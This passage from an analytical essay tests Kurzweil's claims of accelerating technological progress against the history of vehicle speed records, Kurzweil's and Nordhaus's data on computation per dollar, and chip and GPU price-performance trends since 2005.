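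A nuclear rocket with twice the exhaust speed would cut the 8 billion tonnes to about 90,000, which is still too much. The United States tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground in the 1960s and cancelled the programme in 1973. The engines worked, but nobody would pay to fly them, so Kurzweil's fourth premise, that a successor will come in time, failed here.

Ayres's later model, presented in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (1987), fits this history better than a smooth envelope does. It describes progress as a series of breakthroughs and barriers. Research yields large gains just after a breakthrough, then smaller and smaller ones as engineers exhaust the opportunities it opened. The barriers come from the laws of nature and the state of other technologies, so experts can often foresee what the next breakthrough must overcome, but Ayres considered its timing very difficult to predict.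 An envelope curve is useful only if breakthroughs come at roughly predictable times.

For jets, demand ran out first. The Blackbird took photographs, and satellites took over most of that work. In 1979, Lienhard himself doubted that much motivation remained to raise air speeds. His rule about motivation therefore gave him a reason not to extend the trend, so it would be unfair to treat the 228,000 mph figure as his forecast.

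Passengers would have welcomed shorter flights, but there was a limit to what they would pay for them. According to *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the cruising speed of propeller airliners rose from about 100 knots to about 300 in 20 years. The first generation of jets cruised at about 450 knots at the end of the 1950s, and most of the jet fleet of the late 1990s cruised at about 500 (575 mph), an increase of less than 0.3% a year. Concorde flew passengers at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, but it burned too much fuel and made too much noise for airlines to buy many. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Speed Improvement Potential by Transport Mode* likewise attributes the slow progress of several kinds of transport since the 1960s to energy use and technical limits.

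The extrapolated speed would not have been useful on Earth even if energy were free. A vehicle accelerating as fast as a falling object, which is about the limit of what ordinary passengers would tolerate, would need nearly three hours to reach 228,000 mph. By then it would have covered about 330,000 miles, more than the distance to the Moon.

Crews stopped going faster mainly because of cost. Physics made each further gain in speed more expensive than the last, and once the race to the Moon was over, few people had a reason to pay for it.

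### Whether speed was the wrong variable

Peter Frase's *The Perils of Extrapolation* (2011) used this history to argue against commentators who expected Moore's law to continue indefinitely. Frase drew on the science fiction novelist Charles Stross, who recalled that around 1950 people expected the great future improvements to come in transport speed, and hardly anyone foresaw the automation of information. Stross noted that a graph of computing power up to 1900 looks very similar to a graph of top speed, nearly flat for most of history. Computing then took off in the mid-twentieth century, while transport levelled off. Frase concluded that the major breakthroughs were now coming from communications, and he thought that microprocessors would probably level off too.

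The history of speed is more awkward for Kurzweil than Frase's use of it suggests. Kurzweil already accepts that chips will level off, and Stross allows that a series of overlapping S-curves might look like one continuing curve. But top speed measures performance across a series of technologies, from horses through trains and aircraft to rockets, and the overall curve still levelled off.

Kurzweil's defenders can answer that the speed of the fastest vehicle was the wrong thing to measure. People want to reach places, or each other, and top speed is a poor measure of how easily they can. It also ignores price. A better measure is the distance an average American travels in a day, which grew by about 2.7% a year from 1880 to the end of the twentieth century, as cars and then planes replaced horses and trains. Since daily travel time hardly changes, this distance roughly measures everyday speed.

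A forecaster who had tracked daily distance in 1953 would have had no warning of space flight, the one thing the speed curve is famous for predicting correctly. Few people called speed the wrong variable while it was still rising. Stine picked it as "one of the simplest and most obvious of trend curves". Broderick (1997), in the mailing-list post *STINE*, quoted his own book's description of Stine's trends as "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories", but by then 1982 was long past. The same criticism would apply to any envelope curve, including those that forecast correctly.

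Better grounds for doubt were available in 1953. Physicists knew the speed of light was a limit, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the rocket equation in 1903. Anyone who applied the equation could have seen, before the record stalled, that each further gain in speed would take more propellant than the last. The trend in computation per dollar needs a similar test, one that doesn't depend on how straight its line has been so far.

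## Computation per dollar from 1890 to 2005

Kurzweil built his argument on computing. He printed the data for each machine on his chart in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), so anyone can recalculate the trend. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compiled data on a much larger set of machines. Both series show that the computing a dollar buys grew enormously after 1945, but they differ sharply for the decades before.

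### How Kurzweil built the chart

Kurzweil chose 49 "notable" machines. Five were mechanical, three used relays, eleven used vacuum tubes, twelve used separate transistors and eighteen used integrated circuits. For each he found how long it took to add two numbers, and he counted one addition as one calculation. ENIAC, an American electronic computer of 1946, took 0.0002 seconds, or 5,000 calculations per second. He then converted each purchase price into 1998 dollars with the consumer price index, which turned ENIAC's $750,000 into $6,265,000. Dividing speed by price gives ENIAC 0.8 calculations per second for every $1,000.

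| Year | Machine | Method | Additions per second | Price (1998 dollars) | Calculations per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Monroe calculator | Mechanical | 0.033 | 576,000 | 0.000058 |
| 1941 | Zuse 3 | Relays | 3.3 | 72,000 | 0.046 |
| 1946 | ENIAC | Vacuum tubes | 5,000 | 6,265,000 | 0.80 |
| 1965 | DEC PDP-8 | Transistors | 167,000 | 93,000 | 1,792 |
| 1977 | Apple II | Integrated circuits | 100,000 | 3,722 | 26,870 |
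| 1998 | Pentium II PC | Integrated circuits | 200 million | 1,500 | 133 million |

Others had drawn such curves before Kurzweil. The roboticist Hans Moravec published one in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and Kurzweil drew on his work. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, which lists the sources for the chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book, includes both *Mind Children* and a later data file of Moravec's. In the caption to a newer chart in *Figure from ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) described a thousandfold gain in speed over hand calculation from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, which means speed doubled every four years and then every two. He also pointed out that his curve bent upward on a logarithmic scale.

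Kurzweil's measure favours small machines because it counts every addition equally, however long the numbers are. The Altair 8800, a 1975 hobbyist's computer, added 8-bit numbers (up to 255), while the 1979 VAX 11/780 added 32-bit numbers (up to about four billion). On the chart, the Altair has nearly ten times the price-performance of the VAX. The mix of machines also changes over time. Most entries from the 1950s are large computers that only institutions could buy, and every entry after 1980 is a personal computer. Cheap computing did move to personal computers, but some of the line's steepness comes from that move rather than from improvements within any one kind of machine.

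Measures that count more than additions can reverse the ranking of large and small computers. In the 1960s Kenneth Knight of RAND, an American research organisation, rated computers on about 30 characteristics, including the speed of data input and printing. Grosch's law, a rule of thumb from the period, held that performance rose with the square of cost, so big machines gave the best value. *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers*, a reanalysis of Knight's data, found that performance rose at least that steeply. On Kurzweil's chart, however, the small PDP-8 of 1965 provides 36 times as much computation per dollar as the large IBM 360 Model 75 of 1966.

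According to the same reanalysis, a dollar bought only about 15% more time each year on a machine of a given speed between 1953 and 1961, which is a doubling every five years. Customers got much more computing for their money mainly by renting faster machines, which cost more per hour but did disproportionately more work. A small firm that didn't need a faster machine would have seen far slower progress than Kurzweil's line suggests.

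Measuring speed by addition time also overstates how fast programs ran. Kurzweil's table gives the IBM 7090, a transistor mainframe of 1959, 250,000 calculations per second. Slashdot's *a quadrillion mainframes on your lap* reports an estimate of about 100,000 instructions per second, which is lower because most instructions took several clock cycles. This 2.5-fold difference hardly matters on a chart that spans thirteen powers of ten.

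### The earliest machines

Larger errors affect the early part of the chart. Its first machine, Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, was never completed. Babbage designed it in the 1830s and worked on it until his death in 1871. Kurzweil openly stated that he placed it at 1900 because he estimated that its mechanical technology became feasible then. Including the engine has little effect on the doubling time. A least-squares line through the logarithms of computation per dollar for the eight machines up to 1941 gives 3.8 years, compared with 4.1 years without the engine.

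The Monroe calculator matters more. Kurzweil lists this desk machine at $35,000 in 1911 dollars, or 84 years' pay for a clerk earning eight dollars a week, but desk calculators of the period sold for a few hundred dollars. If the true price was $350, the doubling time up to 1941 (again excluding Babbage's engine) becomes 6.5 years.

The early speeds also look wrong. The table gives 30 seconds for an addition on the Monroe and 50 seconds on a 1908 Hollerith tabulator. According to Nordhaus, a person with a pencil can add two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds. A test that Burroughs published in 1909 found a clerk six times faster with its calculator than by hand. Kurzweil may have had longer numbers in mind. But a $350 Monroe six times as fast as a pencil would have had about three times the price-performance of the Zuse 3, the best relay computer on the chart, 30 years earlier. The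 chart would then show no clear upward trend before the war for the later growth to continue.

Kurzweil often dated the trend from the American census of 1890, for which Herman Hollerith built machines that read punched cards. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) said the 49 computers went back to that equipment. But the table in his 1999 book has no machine from 1890, and the earliest machine it lists that was actually built dates from 1908.

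### The doubling times

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil charted 49 machines and fitted a fourth-order polynomial, a curve that can bend several times. He reported that "a straight line is close to what I got", with a slight upward bend. His 2001 essay, which also charted 49 machines, emphasised the acceleration much more. He wrote "I didn't get a straight line" and described the result as a second level of exponential growth. According to the essay, speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was now doubling every year.

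The two earlier rates fit Kurzweil's table reasonably well, though the first depends on the doubtful early entries. Typical machines improved about 250-fold between 1949–51 and 1965–66, doubling every 24 months. The yearly doubling depends on three personal computers, from 1993, 1996 and 1998, because the table has no others after 1987. The 1993 entry is suspect. Kurzweil lists that year's Pentium PC at 10 million additions a second, but the first Pentium chips ran at 60 or 66 million cycles a second and could finish an addition in one cycle. Correcting that entry alone lengthens the 1993–98 doubling time from one year to about two. The average doubling time from 1987 to 1998, about 14 months, is more reliable.

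Progress also slowed between the second period and the third. The best machine of 1965, the PDP-8, offered 1,792 calculations per second per $1,000. The best machines of 1982, the IBM PC and a Compaq with the same figures, offered 126,600. Computation per dollar therefore doubled every 33 months, more slowly than the two years Kurzweil gives for the 1950s and early 1960s. If progress had accelerated steadily, the doubling time should have kept getting shorter.

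Kurzweil also liked to compare newer computers with the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he arrived there in the 1960s, which filled a large room. In 2006 he counted 24 doublings of price-performance since that machine, a factor of about 17 million. From 1967 to the mid-2000s, that averages one doubling roughly every 19 months. This is about what one would expect if the doubling time had fallen from two years to one, but two data points can't show whether the rate was rising.

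The total also depends on where the comparison starts. MIT's machine was an IBM 7094, a close relative of the 7090, and by Kurzweil's own measure the PDP-8 already offered roughly 70 to 120 times as much computation per dollar. Starting from the PDP-8 removes six or seven doublings and lengthens the average doubling time to a little over two years. Kurzweil could fairly object that a PDP-8, with its 12-bit numbers and small memory, couldn't do a mainframe's work. But that objection implies that additions per dollar, the only measure his chart uses, is not an adequate measure of what a computer does for its user.

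### The feedback model

Kurzweil charted the acceleration and also offered an explanation for it. He wrote the explanation as equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The model starts with V, the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.

Better knowledge produces better computers, so he assumed that power is proportional to knowledge:

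V = c₁W

Engineers use computers to learn how to build the next ones, so he assumed that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to how much of it there already is, and the solution is an ordinary exponential:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at time zero. V is proportional to W, so it grows exponentially too.

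To get the acceleration, Kurzweil added money. He assumed that N, the resources people devote to computing, also grows exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing that those resources buy, N times V:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of W used to be a constant, c₁c₂. It is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially itself. The solution is a double exponential:

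W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

The model treats knowledge as one quantity and assumes that each extra unit adds the same amount of computing power. Kurzweil called this conservative because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. But he also assumed that a given amount of computing yields as much new knowledge late in the process as early on, which ignores the possibility that discoveries become harder to make. The model also omits limits on researchers' time, the time needed to build factories, and physical limits. Its equations describe smooth growth without representing paradigms such as the vacuum tube or the silicon chip, so they can't explain why a successor to either should appear when engineers need one.

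Small changes to the assumptions change the outcome completely. Suppose knowledge grows as a power of itself:

dW/dt = kWᵃ

When a is 1, growth is exponential. When a is 1/2, because discoveries get harder, knowledge eventually grows only as the square of time. When a is 2, knowledge goes to infinity on a definite date, as Stine's speed curve did. Kurzweil worked through values above 1 and rejected them, partly because matter and energy are finite and partly because the data looked like a double exponential. Because he used the data to help choose the equation, the fit between them isn't separate evidence for the equation.

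The model predicts that the growth rate rises in proportion to N, so when spending doubles, the doubling time should halve. Nordhaus estimates that computers, software and office equipment were 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, a 23-fold rise in share, and the capital stock as a whole also grew. If capital is a rough guide to N, a doubling time of 18 months after the war should have fallen below one month by 2000. Nordhaus found that it was about 14 months. Extra spending probably sped up progress, but by far less than the model predicts.

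The appendix also contains a formula fitted to the twentieth-century data. With S as calculations per second per $1,000,

S = 10^(6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time of computation per dollar fell from about 4 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 14 months in 2000. Kurzweil used this trend to forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. The last machine on his 2024 chart falls short of that by a factor of dozens.

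### Nordhaus's reconstruction

Nordhaus gathered price and performance data on 253 devices and divided the history of computing into seven stages: hand calculation, mechanical calculators, electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. He set the performance of hand calculation to 1, based on a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

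No single test can compare an adding machine with a modern PC, so he linked several together. For the earliest devices he used the time to add. For computers from the war to the 1970s he relied mainly on instructions per second and on Knight's ratings. For recent machines he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers run and time. He also used a formula of Moravec's, which measures power as

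[6 + log₂(memory) + (word length)/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

Word length is the number of binary digits a machine handles at once. Unlike Kurzweil's measure, this one increases with word length and memory size.

Errors can build up when tests are chained together, so Nordhaus checked by timing a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications, which took 60. By Moravec's formula, these times put the Dell at 470 billion times hand calculation. The chained index gives 410 billion, so little error had accumulated. On addition time alone, the Dell is only about 22 billion times as fast as a person. The choice of measure therefore changes the result by a factor of about 20, which is large but accounts for only about four of the nearly 40 doublings.

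He treated prices more carefully than Kurzweil, using the yearly cost of owning a machine instead of its purchase price. He counted 10% for interest and 10% for depreciation, spread this over 2,000 hours of use, and added operating costs. By 2006, computing had improved on hand calculation by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, with the low figures for speed and the high ones for cost relative to wages.

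Almost all of this improvement came after the Second World War. Nordhaus tested for a break in the trend and found that 1944 was the most likely year, though the data couldn't clearly distinguish it from the years on either side. His estimates are logarithmic growth rates, so a doubling in one year counts as 69%. The figures below are his estimates converted to ordinary percentages.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
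|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945–55 | 57% | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | 53% | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | 44% | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | 24% | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | 110% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 14 months |

The pre-war figure is too small to distinguish from zero. A simpler comparison of typical machines from each period gives growth of 1 to 4% a year before 1940, which Nordhaus thought was probably close to the growth rate of the whole economy. *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier draft of his paper, estimated the gain over the century before the war at perhaps tenfold.

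Kurzweil's three-year doubling time implies that computing per dollar grew about 10,000-fold between 1910 and 1950. Nordhaus's estimates imply that it grew about twelvefold, nearly all of it after 1945. Nordhaus's early data are poor. He found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine could differ by a factor of three. If the 1910 and 1950 estimates were each off by that much in opposite directions, the actual growth could have been about a hundredfold, which is still only about a hundredth of what Kurzweil's doubling time implies.

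Wages probably explain part of the difference. Under Nordhaus's accounting, a $350 calculator cost its owner about $70 a year, while a clerk earning $8 a week cost $416 a year, so even a free machine would have cut the combined cost by only about a seventh. Kurzweil left out the operator's wages, so on his chart halving the price of a calculator doubles its computation per dollar.

Before the war, the best calculators were also only ten to a hundred times as fast as hand calculation, well below Moravec's figure of a thousand. As late as 1946, an abacus champion from Japan's postal ministry beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan at a Tokyo contest. He took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while his opponent took 120.

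Kurzweil's claim of one smooth curve across the century therefore fails. A nearly flat line up to the war and a steep one after it describe the data better. A smooth curve drawn through both periods will bend upward even if neither line does, so much of the apparent acceleration over the century may come from this one break.

The steep part does show some acceleration. Cost per computation fell fast enough to double price-performance every 22 months from 1945 to 1980, and every 13 months after 1980. But the doubling time lengthened in each of the first four post-war decades before it dropped suddenly, which isn't the path that Kurzweil's model predicts. (Whether double exponentials fit other technologies is a question for larger collections of data.)

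Part of Kurzweil's case holds up, since rapid growth began with vacuum tubes, before the transistor and some 20 years before Moore's first plot. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), which reported that performance gains had weakened after 2004, called Kurzweil's exact numbers "open to debate" but considered it clear that performance had grown exponentially over the entire century. Nordhaus's data support that claim only for the second half of the century.

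### A tabulator and a modern computer

Hollerith's tabulator counted how many people fell into given categories, but it couldn't subtract, multiply or divide. In a government test in 1889, it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or one every 1.9 seconds. By 2006, a common benchmark for PCs included playing chess, recognising faces and simulating the physics of quarks.

A ratio between two such machines needs a task that both can do. The ratio is large but finite for counting and adding, and undefined for face recognition, which a tabulator could not do at any price. Ideally, an economist would weight each task by how much people value it and update the weights as new tasks appear, but Nordhaus lacked the data to do this. He argued that his index, if anything, understates progress because it omits the value of newly possible tasks.

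That point about usefulness is fair, but it weakens the idea that a single functional measure runs through all the paradigms. Miles per hour meant the same thing for a locomotive as for a rocket, whereas "calculations per second" means counting cards in 1890, adding numbers in 1950, and running a mix of commercial and scientific programs in 2005. Nordhaus's measure closely follows addition time from 1900 to 1978, so the changes of definition probably didn't create the growth. They still make a precise growth rate for the whole period meaningless.

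Even on the same machines, different benchmarks can give different rates of improvement. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on 30 PCs that went on sale over eleven months. Performance per dollar improved by 46% a year on one and 27% on the other, and the organisations that ran the benchmarks couldn't explain the difference.

The gap between the price of computation and the price of computers is much wider. The US government's price index for computers and their accessories, adjusted for general inflation, fell about 700-fold from 1969 to 2004, while Nordhaus's rate implies that the price of computation fell about 50-million-fold. One reason is that government statisticians priced components and features, not performance, and another is that people increasingly paid for things other than calculation. In late 2005 Dell sold an $809 PC whose processor cost $218, and much of the rest paid for disks,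 ports, software and the box. Both the government index and Nordhaus's rate describe what buyers got for their money, and a forecaster could defend either as the functional measure.

### What happened when the method changed

Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that each new paradigm "came along just when needed". The figures below, drawn from his own table, test this claim. Each measures the gap between the best machine of an old method and the first machine of the new method that beat it.

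| Change of method | Old machine | New machine | Gain | Doubling time over the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical to relays | IBM Tabulator, 1919 | Zuse 2, 1939 | 8-fold | 6.7 years |
| Relays to vacuum tubes | Zuse 3, 1941 | Colossus, 1943 | 115-fold | 3.5 months |
| Vacuum tubes to transistors | Whirlwind, 1955 | PDP-1, 1960 | 9-fold | 19 months |
| Transistors to integrated circuits | PDP-8, 1965 | Data General Nova, 1973 | 1.9-fold | 8.7 years |

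The largest jump falls almost exactly on Nordhaus's break, but it is also the least trustworthy. Colossus was a British codebreaking machine that read paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and counted patterns. It was not built to add numbers. Without Colossus, the first electronic machine is ENIAC, which came five years after the Zuse 3 and beat it by a factor of 17. That is still a doubling every 15 months, far faster than anything before the war.

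Growth appears to nearly stall at the change to integrated circuits, but the table has no machines between 1968 and 1973 and may omit good ones. Nordhaus, with many more machines, found growth of 44% a year for 1965–75, slower than before but far from a stall. The new methods arrived and growth continued, but the gains at each change were very uneven, much as in a worked example with irregular ceilings and dates.

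### Tuomi's objections

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi challenged this way of writing the history of computing in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), which compared the many versions of Moore's law with the evidence for them. He argued that people had stretched a claim about the cheapest way to make chips into claims about processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that Kurzweil and Tuomi would debate the issue at a conference called Accelerating Change.

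Kurzweil had an answer to the complaint about stretching Moore's law, since his argument depends on speed per dollar and not on that law. Nordhaus's results support the distinction, since performance grew 18% a year faster from 1982 to 2001 than Moore's law would indicate. But Kurzweil did not always make this distinction. In his 2006 talk he said that under Moore's law information technologies double their power every year, whereas Moore's 1975 figure was a doubling of components every two years. Tuomi's objection applies to that use of the term, but it does not undermine the chart.

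Tuomi also objects, in the abstract copied in the mailing-list post *An Abstract from Moore's Law by LIkka Tuomi*, that "some of the kinks in historical evolution have been eliminated". Kurzweil's usual defence was the size of the growth, as in his 24 doublings since MIT, and no kink comes close to cancelling a gain that large. But Tuomi's objection still holds for forecasts over a decade, where the kinks matter a great deal. Someone who expected a doubling every two years from 1975 would have predicted a 32-fold gain by 1985, but Nordhaus's rate gives about ninefold. Extending that slower rate to 1995 would have predicted another ninefold gain, but the rate for that decade gives about 1,700-fold.

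He also made the harsher charge that writers had created scientific facts "when needed". This is partly fair to say of Kurzweil. The date of the Analytical Engine is an estimate for a machine that nobody finished, and the price of the Monroe calculator is almost certainly wrong. But Kurzweil published every figure and explained the date, so others can find the mistakes. The errors are too small to cast doubt on the trend after 1945, but before then they are as large as the trend itself.

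Finally, Tuomi held that true innovation is unpredictable. Kurzweil answered this kind of doubt by arguing that the approaching end of one paradigm spurs research on the next. It is hard to tell from the computing data who is right. If rapid growth began only around 1945, it includes just two of Kurzweil's paradigm changes, from tubes to transistors and from transistors to integrated circuits. In Nordhaus's figures for typical machines, computation per dollar doubled about 42 times between hand calculation and the early 2000s. About 22 of those doublings came after the 1970s, when engineers were improving microprocessors descended from a single Intel chip of 1971 and had no new paradigm to move to.

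## Chips and computation per dollar since 2005

Kurzweil published his argument in 2001, so the years since then are a fair test of it. He expected the exponential trends in narrow measures of chip progress to end while computation per dollar kept growing. Those trends did end, starting with clock speed, and computation per dollar kept growing, but more slowly than he forecast. The size of the shortfall depends on which chips and which kind of arithmetic one counts.

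### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. In conference slides, the MIT researcher Thompson (2020) put a typical processor at 25 MHz (25 million steps) in 1985 and 3 GHz (3 billion) in 2002. That is a 120-fold rise in 17 years, or a doubling about every two and a half years.

Engineers could speed up the clock without overheating the chip because of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM set out in 1974. The power that a transistor uses is roughly

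P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old length. C and V also fall to about 0.7 of their old values, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half what it was. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat than before.

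This stopped working around 2004, because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Transistors built for very low voltages never switch off completely, so they always leak current. If V stays the same, the power per transistor is multiplied by 0.7 × 1.4, or about 1, so twice as many transistors produce twice the heat in the same area. Naffziger (2006), a processor designer, asked why the "amazing frequency increases of the past decade" had levelled off, and the first reason he gave was power.

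The chip industry had published forecasts of clock speed in its shared roadmap, to which more than 800 people contributed. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) presents the 2001 edition. The table compares that edition's projections with a simple extension of the trend from 1985 to 2002.

| Year | 1985–2002 trend extended (GHz) | 2001 roadmap (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 12 | 6.7 |
| 2010 | 28 | 11.5 |
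| 2013 | 66 | 19.3 |
| 2016 | 155 | 28.8 |

Desktop processors stayed near 4 GHz. One Intel chip from 2024 reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts, but even that is below the roadmap's figure for 2007.

Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, warned that clock speeds could not keep doubling with each generation of chips. About half of the earlier gains had come from doing less work in each step, and designers were close to the practical limit of this approach. The roadmap's contributors also expected leakage to rise a hundredfold between 2001 and 2007. They therefore assumed that clock speeds would double every three years until 2010 and every five years after that. Their forecast for 2016 was less than a fifth of the simple extrapolation, but it was still about seven times too high.

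Near-term forecasts had also risen just before the stall. According to the trade website Design & Reuse, the 1999 edition forecast 4.15 GHz for 2005, and the 2001 edition raised that to 5.2 GHz.

Kurzweil relied on the same forecasts. His 2005 book has a chart of clock speeds whose source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, attributes all the points from 2001 to 2016 to the roadmap's 2002 update. He never claimed that clock speed was the right measure, so its failure to rise as forecast doesn't refute him, but his forecast of computing power depended on it. In 2001 he explained that chips got twice as many transistors every 24 months and that the circuits also ran twice as fast, which made "an overall quadrupling of computational power", equivalent to a doubling every year. Without the faster clocks, the same reasoning gives a doubling every two years.

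### Transistor density and cost

Transistors kept shrinking after clock speeds stopped rising. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Brooks explained that they could shrink so far because a digital circuit only has to distinguish yes from no. He compared this to checking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. The answer stays the same if half the sand is removed, and the halving can be repeated until a single grain remains. He judged that after 50 years chipmakers had nearly reached the equivalent of a single grain.

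The slowdown became visible in about 2014. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) reported that Intel had reissued an older design in 2014 because of problems with its next generation of transistors, and had then postponed the following generation. If Moore's law means a doubling of transistor density every two years, Kurzweil's forecast that it would end by 2019 was therefore a good one.

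*Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (Friedman and Hanbicki, 2021) complained that people could always find some reading of Moore's law under which it still held, so nobody could test it. Nvidia's AI chips show how this can happen. The P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The Blackwell Ultra of 2025 has 208 billion on two pieces that work together as one chip, because chipmaking equipment can't print a single piece much larger than either. The number of transistors doubled every 2.4 years if both pieces are counted, which is close to Moore's law, but only every 3.3 years if the count is per piece.

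The newer chip also costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. A dollar buys only about 2.5 times as many transistors as it did nine years earlier, which is a doubling about every seven years. If the price of a chip had stayed constant, Moore's law would have given about 23 times as many. The price also covers the chip's memory and Nvidia's large profit, so the cost of making a transistor probably fell faster than the price per transistor. But a forecaster who had chosen to track transistors per dollar in 2001 would have seen the trend slow considerably.

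Yet the newer chip offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar, by Epoch AI's measure. Most of that gain must have come from something other than cheaper transistors.

### Ordinary processors

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), the economists Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's series on the cost of computation to 2022. They took performance scores from the SPEC benchmarks, which time real programs, and linked the 2000, 2006 and 2017 versions using machines that had run more than one version. They then matched each processor to its price, partly using old copies of a price-comparison website. The scores come mainly from servers, so the results may not describe home computers or phones.

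SPEC measures a machine's "speed," which is how quickly it finishes one task, and its "rate," or throughput, which is how many tasks it completes in a given time. The difference hardly mattered when a processor did one thing at a time. After 2004, chipmakers used their extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Six cores can run six separate programs at once, but they may not finish any one program sooner.

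How much they help with a single program depends on how much of it can run in parallel. If a share s of the work has to be done in sequence, n cores make the program faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of a program's work has to be done in sequence, six cores run the program four times as fast as one core does, and a thousand cores run it less than ten times as fast.

Coyle and Hampton fitted a trend whose slope could change in 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had just ended, and 2015 to divide the data into roughly equal periods. They report their rates in base-10 logarithms, which look much smaller than ordinary growth rates, so the table converts them into yearly growth in computation per dollar.

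| Measure | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, throughput | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Whole numbers, single task | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Decimals, throughput | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Decimals, single task | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Graphics processors | – | 39% (from 2006) | 21% |

The throughput figures for 2000–05 agree well with the 84% annual growth that Nordhaus found for 1995–2006. Growth slowed sharply after 2005. For whole-number calculations, the doubling time of throughput per dollar lengthened from 14 months to nearly three years, and then to about six years after 2015.

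From 2000 to 2022, throughput per dollar on whole numbers grew about 530-fold, while single-task speed per dollar grew only about 22-fold. A company that runs a website for thousands of customers at once got most of the 530-fold gain, but someone waiting for one long calculation that can't run in parallel got only the 22-fold gain. Throughput and single-task speed are both functional measures, so a forecaster still has to choose between them, as with land speed.

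Coyle and Hampton's price estimates show that the fall in the cost of computation clearly slowed after 2005 on three of the four benchmarks. These estimates don't support the statement in their summary that the slowdown began only in the mid-2010s. Throughput per chip kept growing at the old pace until about 2015, but buyers were paying more for each chip, so growth in throughput per dollar slowed sooner.

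Thompson's estimates put the slowdown earlier still. He found that processor performance per dollar rose 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, 29% from 2004 to 2008, and only 8% from 2008 to 2013. He also calculated that a processor on the old clock-speed trend would have reached about 270 GHz in 2018. The actual 2018 product had six cores at 4 GHz. Even if a program could use all six perfectly, they would total 24 GHz, less than a tenth of the trend.

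If computing had meant only ordinary processors, Kurzweil's broad measure would have slowed almost as badly as the narrow ones.

### Graphics processors and AI chips

The growth moved to another kind of chip, the graphics processor, or GPU, which has thousands of small calculating units that all do the same operation on different data. Engineers designed GPUs to colour the many dots on a screen, but the chips also suit neural networks, the software behind modern AI, because their computation consists mostly of huge numbers of identical multiplications and additions.

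The slowdown in ordinary processors helped GPUs and other specialised chips to spread. Suppose a specialised chip is twice as fast as an ordinary one. If ordinary chips improve by 48% a year, they catch up in less than two years, and the specialised chip may not repay the cost of designing it. At 8% a year, catching up takes nine years. Thompson calculated that a company must sell 1 million chips to break even on such a design at the faster rate, but only 81,000 at the slower one. This is good evidence for Kurzweil's claim that when progress in one method slows, money moves to its successors. GPUs also already had a niche market in video games, just as transistors had in portable radios.

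How fast computation per dollar grew on these chips depends on which chips are sampled and the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covered 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. The most detailed recent study, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), covers 102 Nvidia chips for data centres. In the table, labels such as "16-bit" give the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

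| Sample and measure | Growth per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs, 2006–21 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used for machine learning, 2006–21 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit, 2007–25 | 41% | 2.0 years |
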